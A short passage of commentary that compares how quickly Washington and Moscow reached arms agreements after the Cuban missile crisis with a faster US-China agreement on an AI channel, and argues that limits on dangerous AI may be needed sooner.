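The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gives some idea of how quickly governments can act after a bad scare. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline eight months later and on the partial test ban less than two months after that, but they didn't limit the number of their long-range missiles until 1972. The United States and China agreed on their AI channel faster than Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline, and after a much smaller scare. But if very dangerous systems are as close as Christiano fears, the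 United States and China don't have ten years to agree on a limit.
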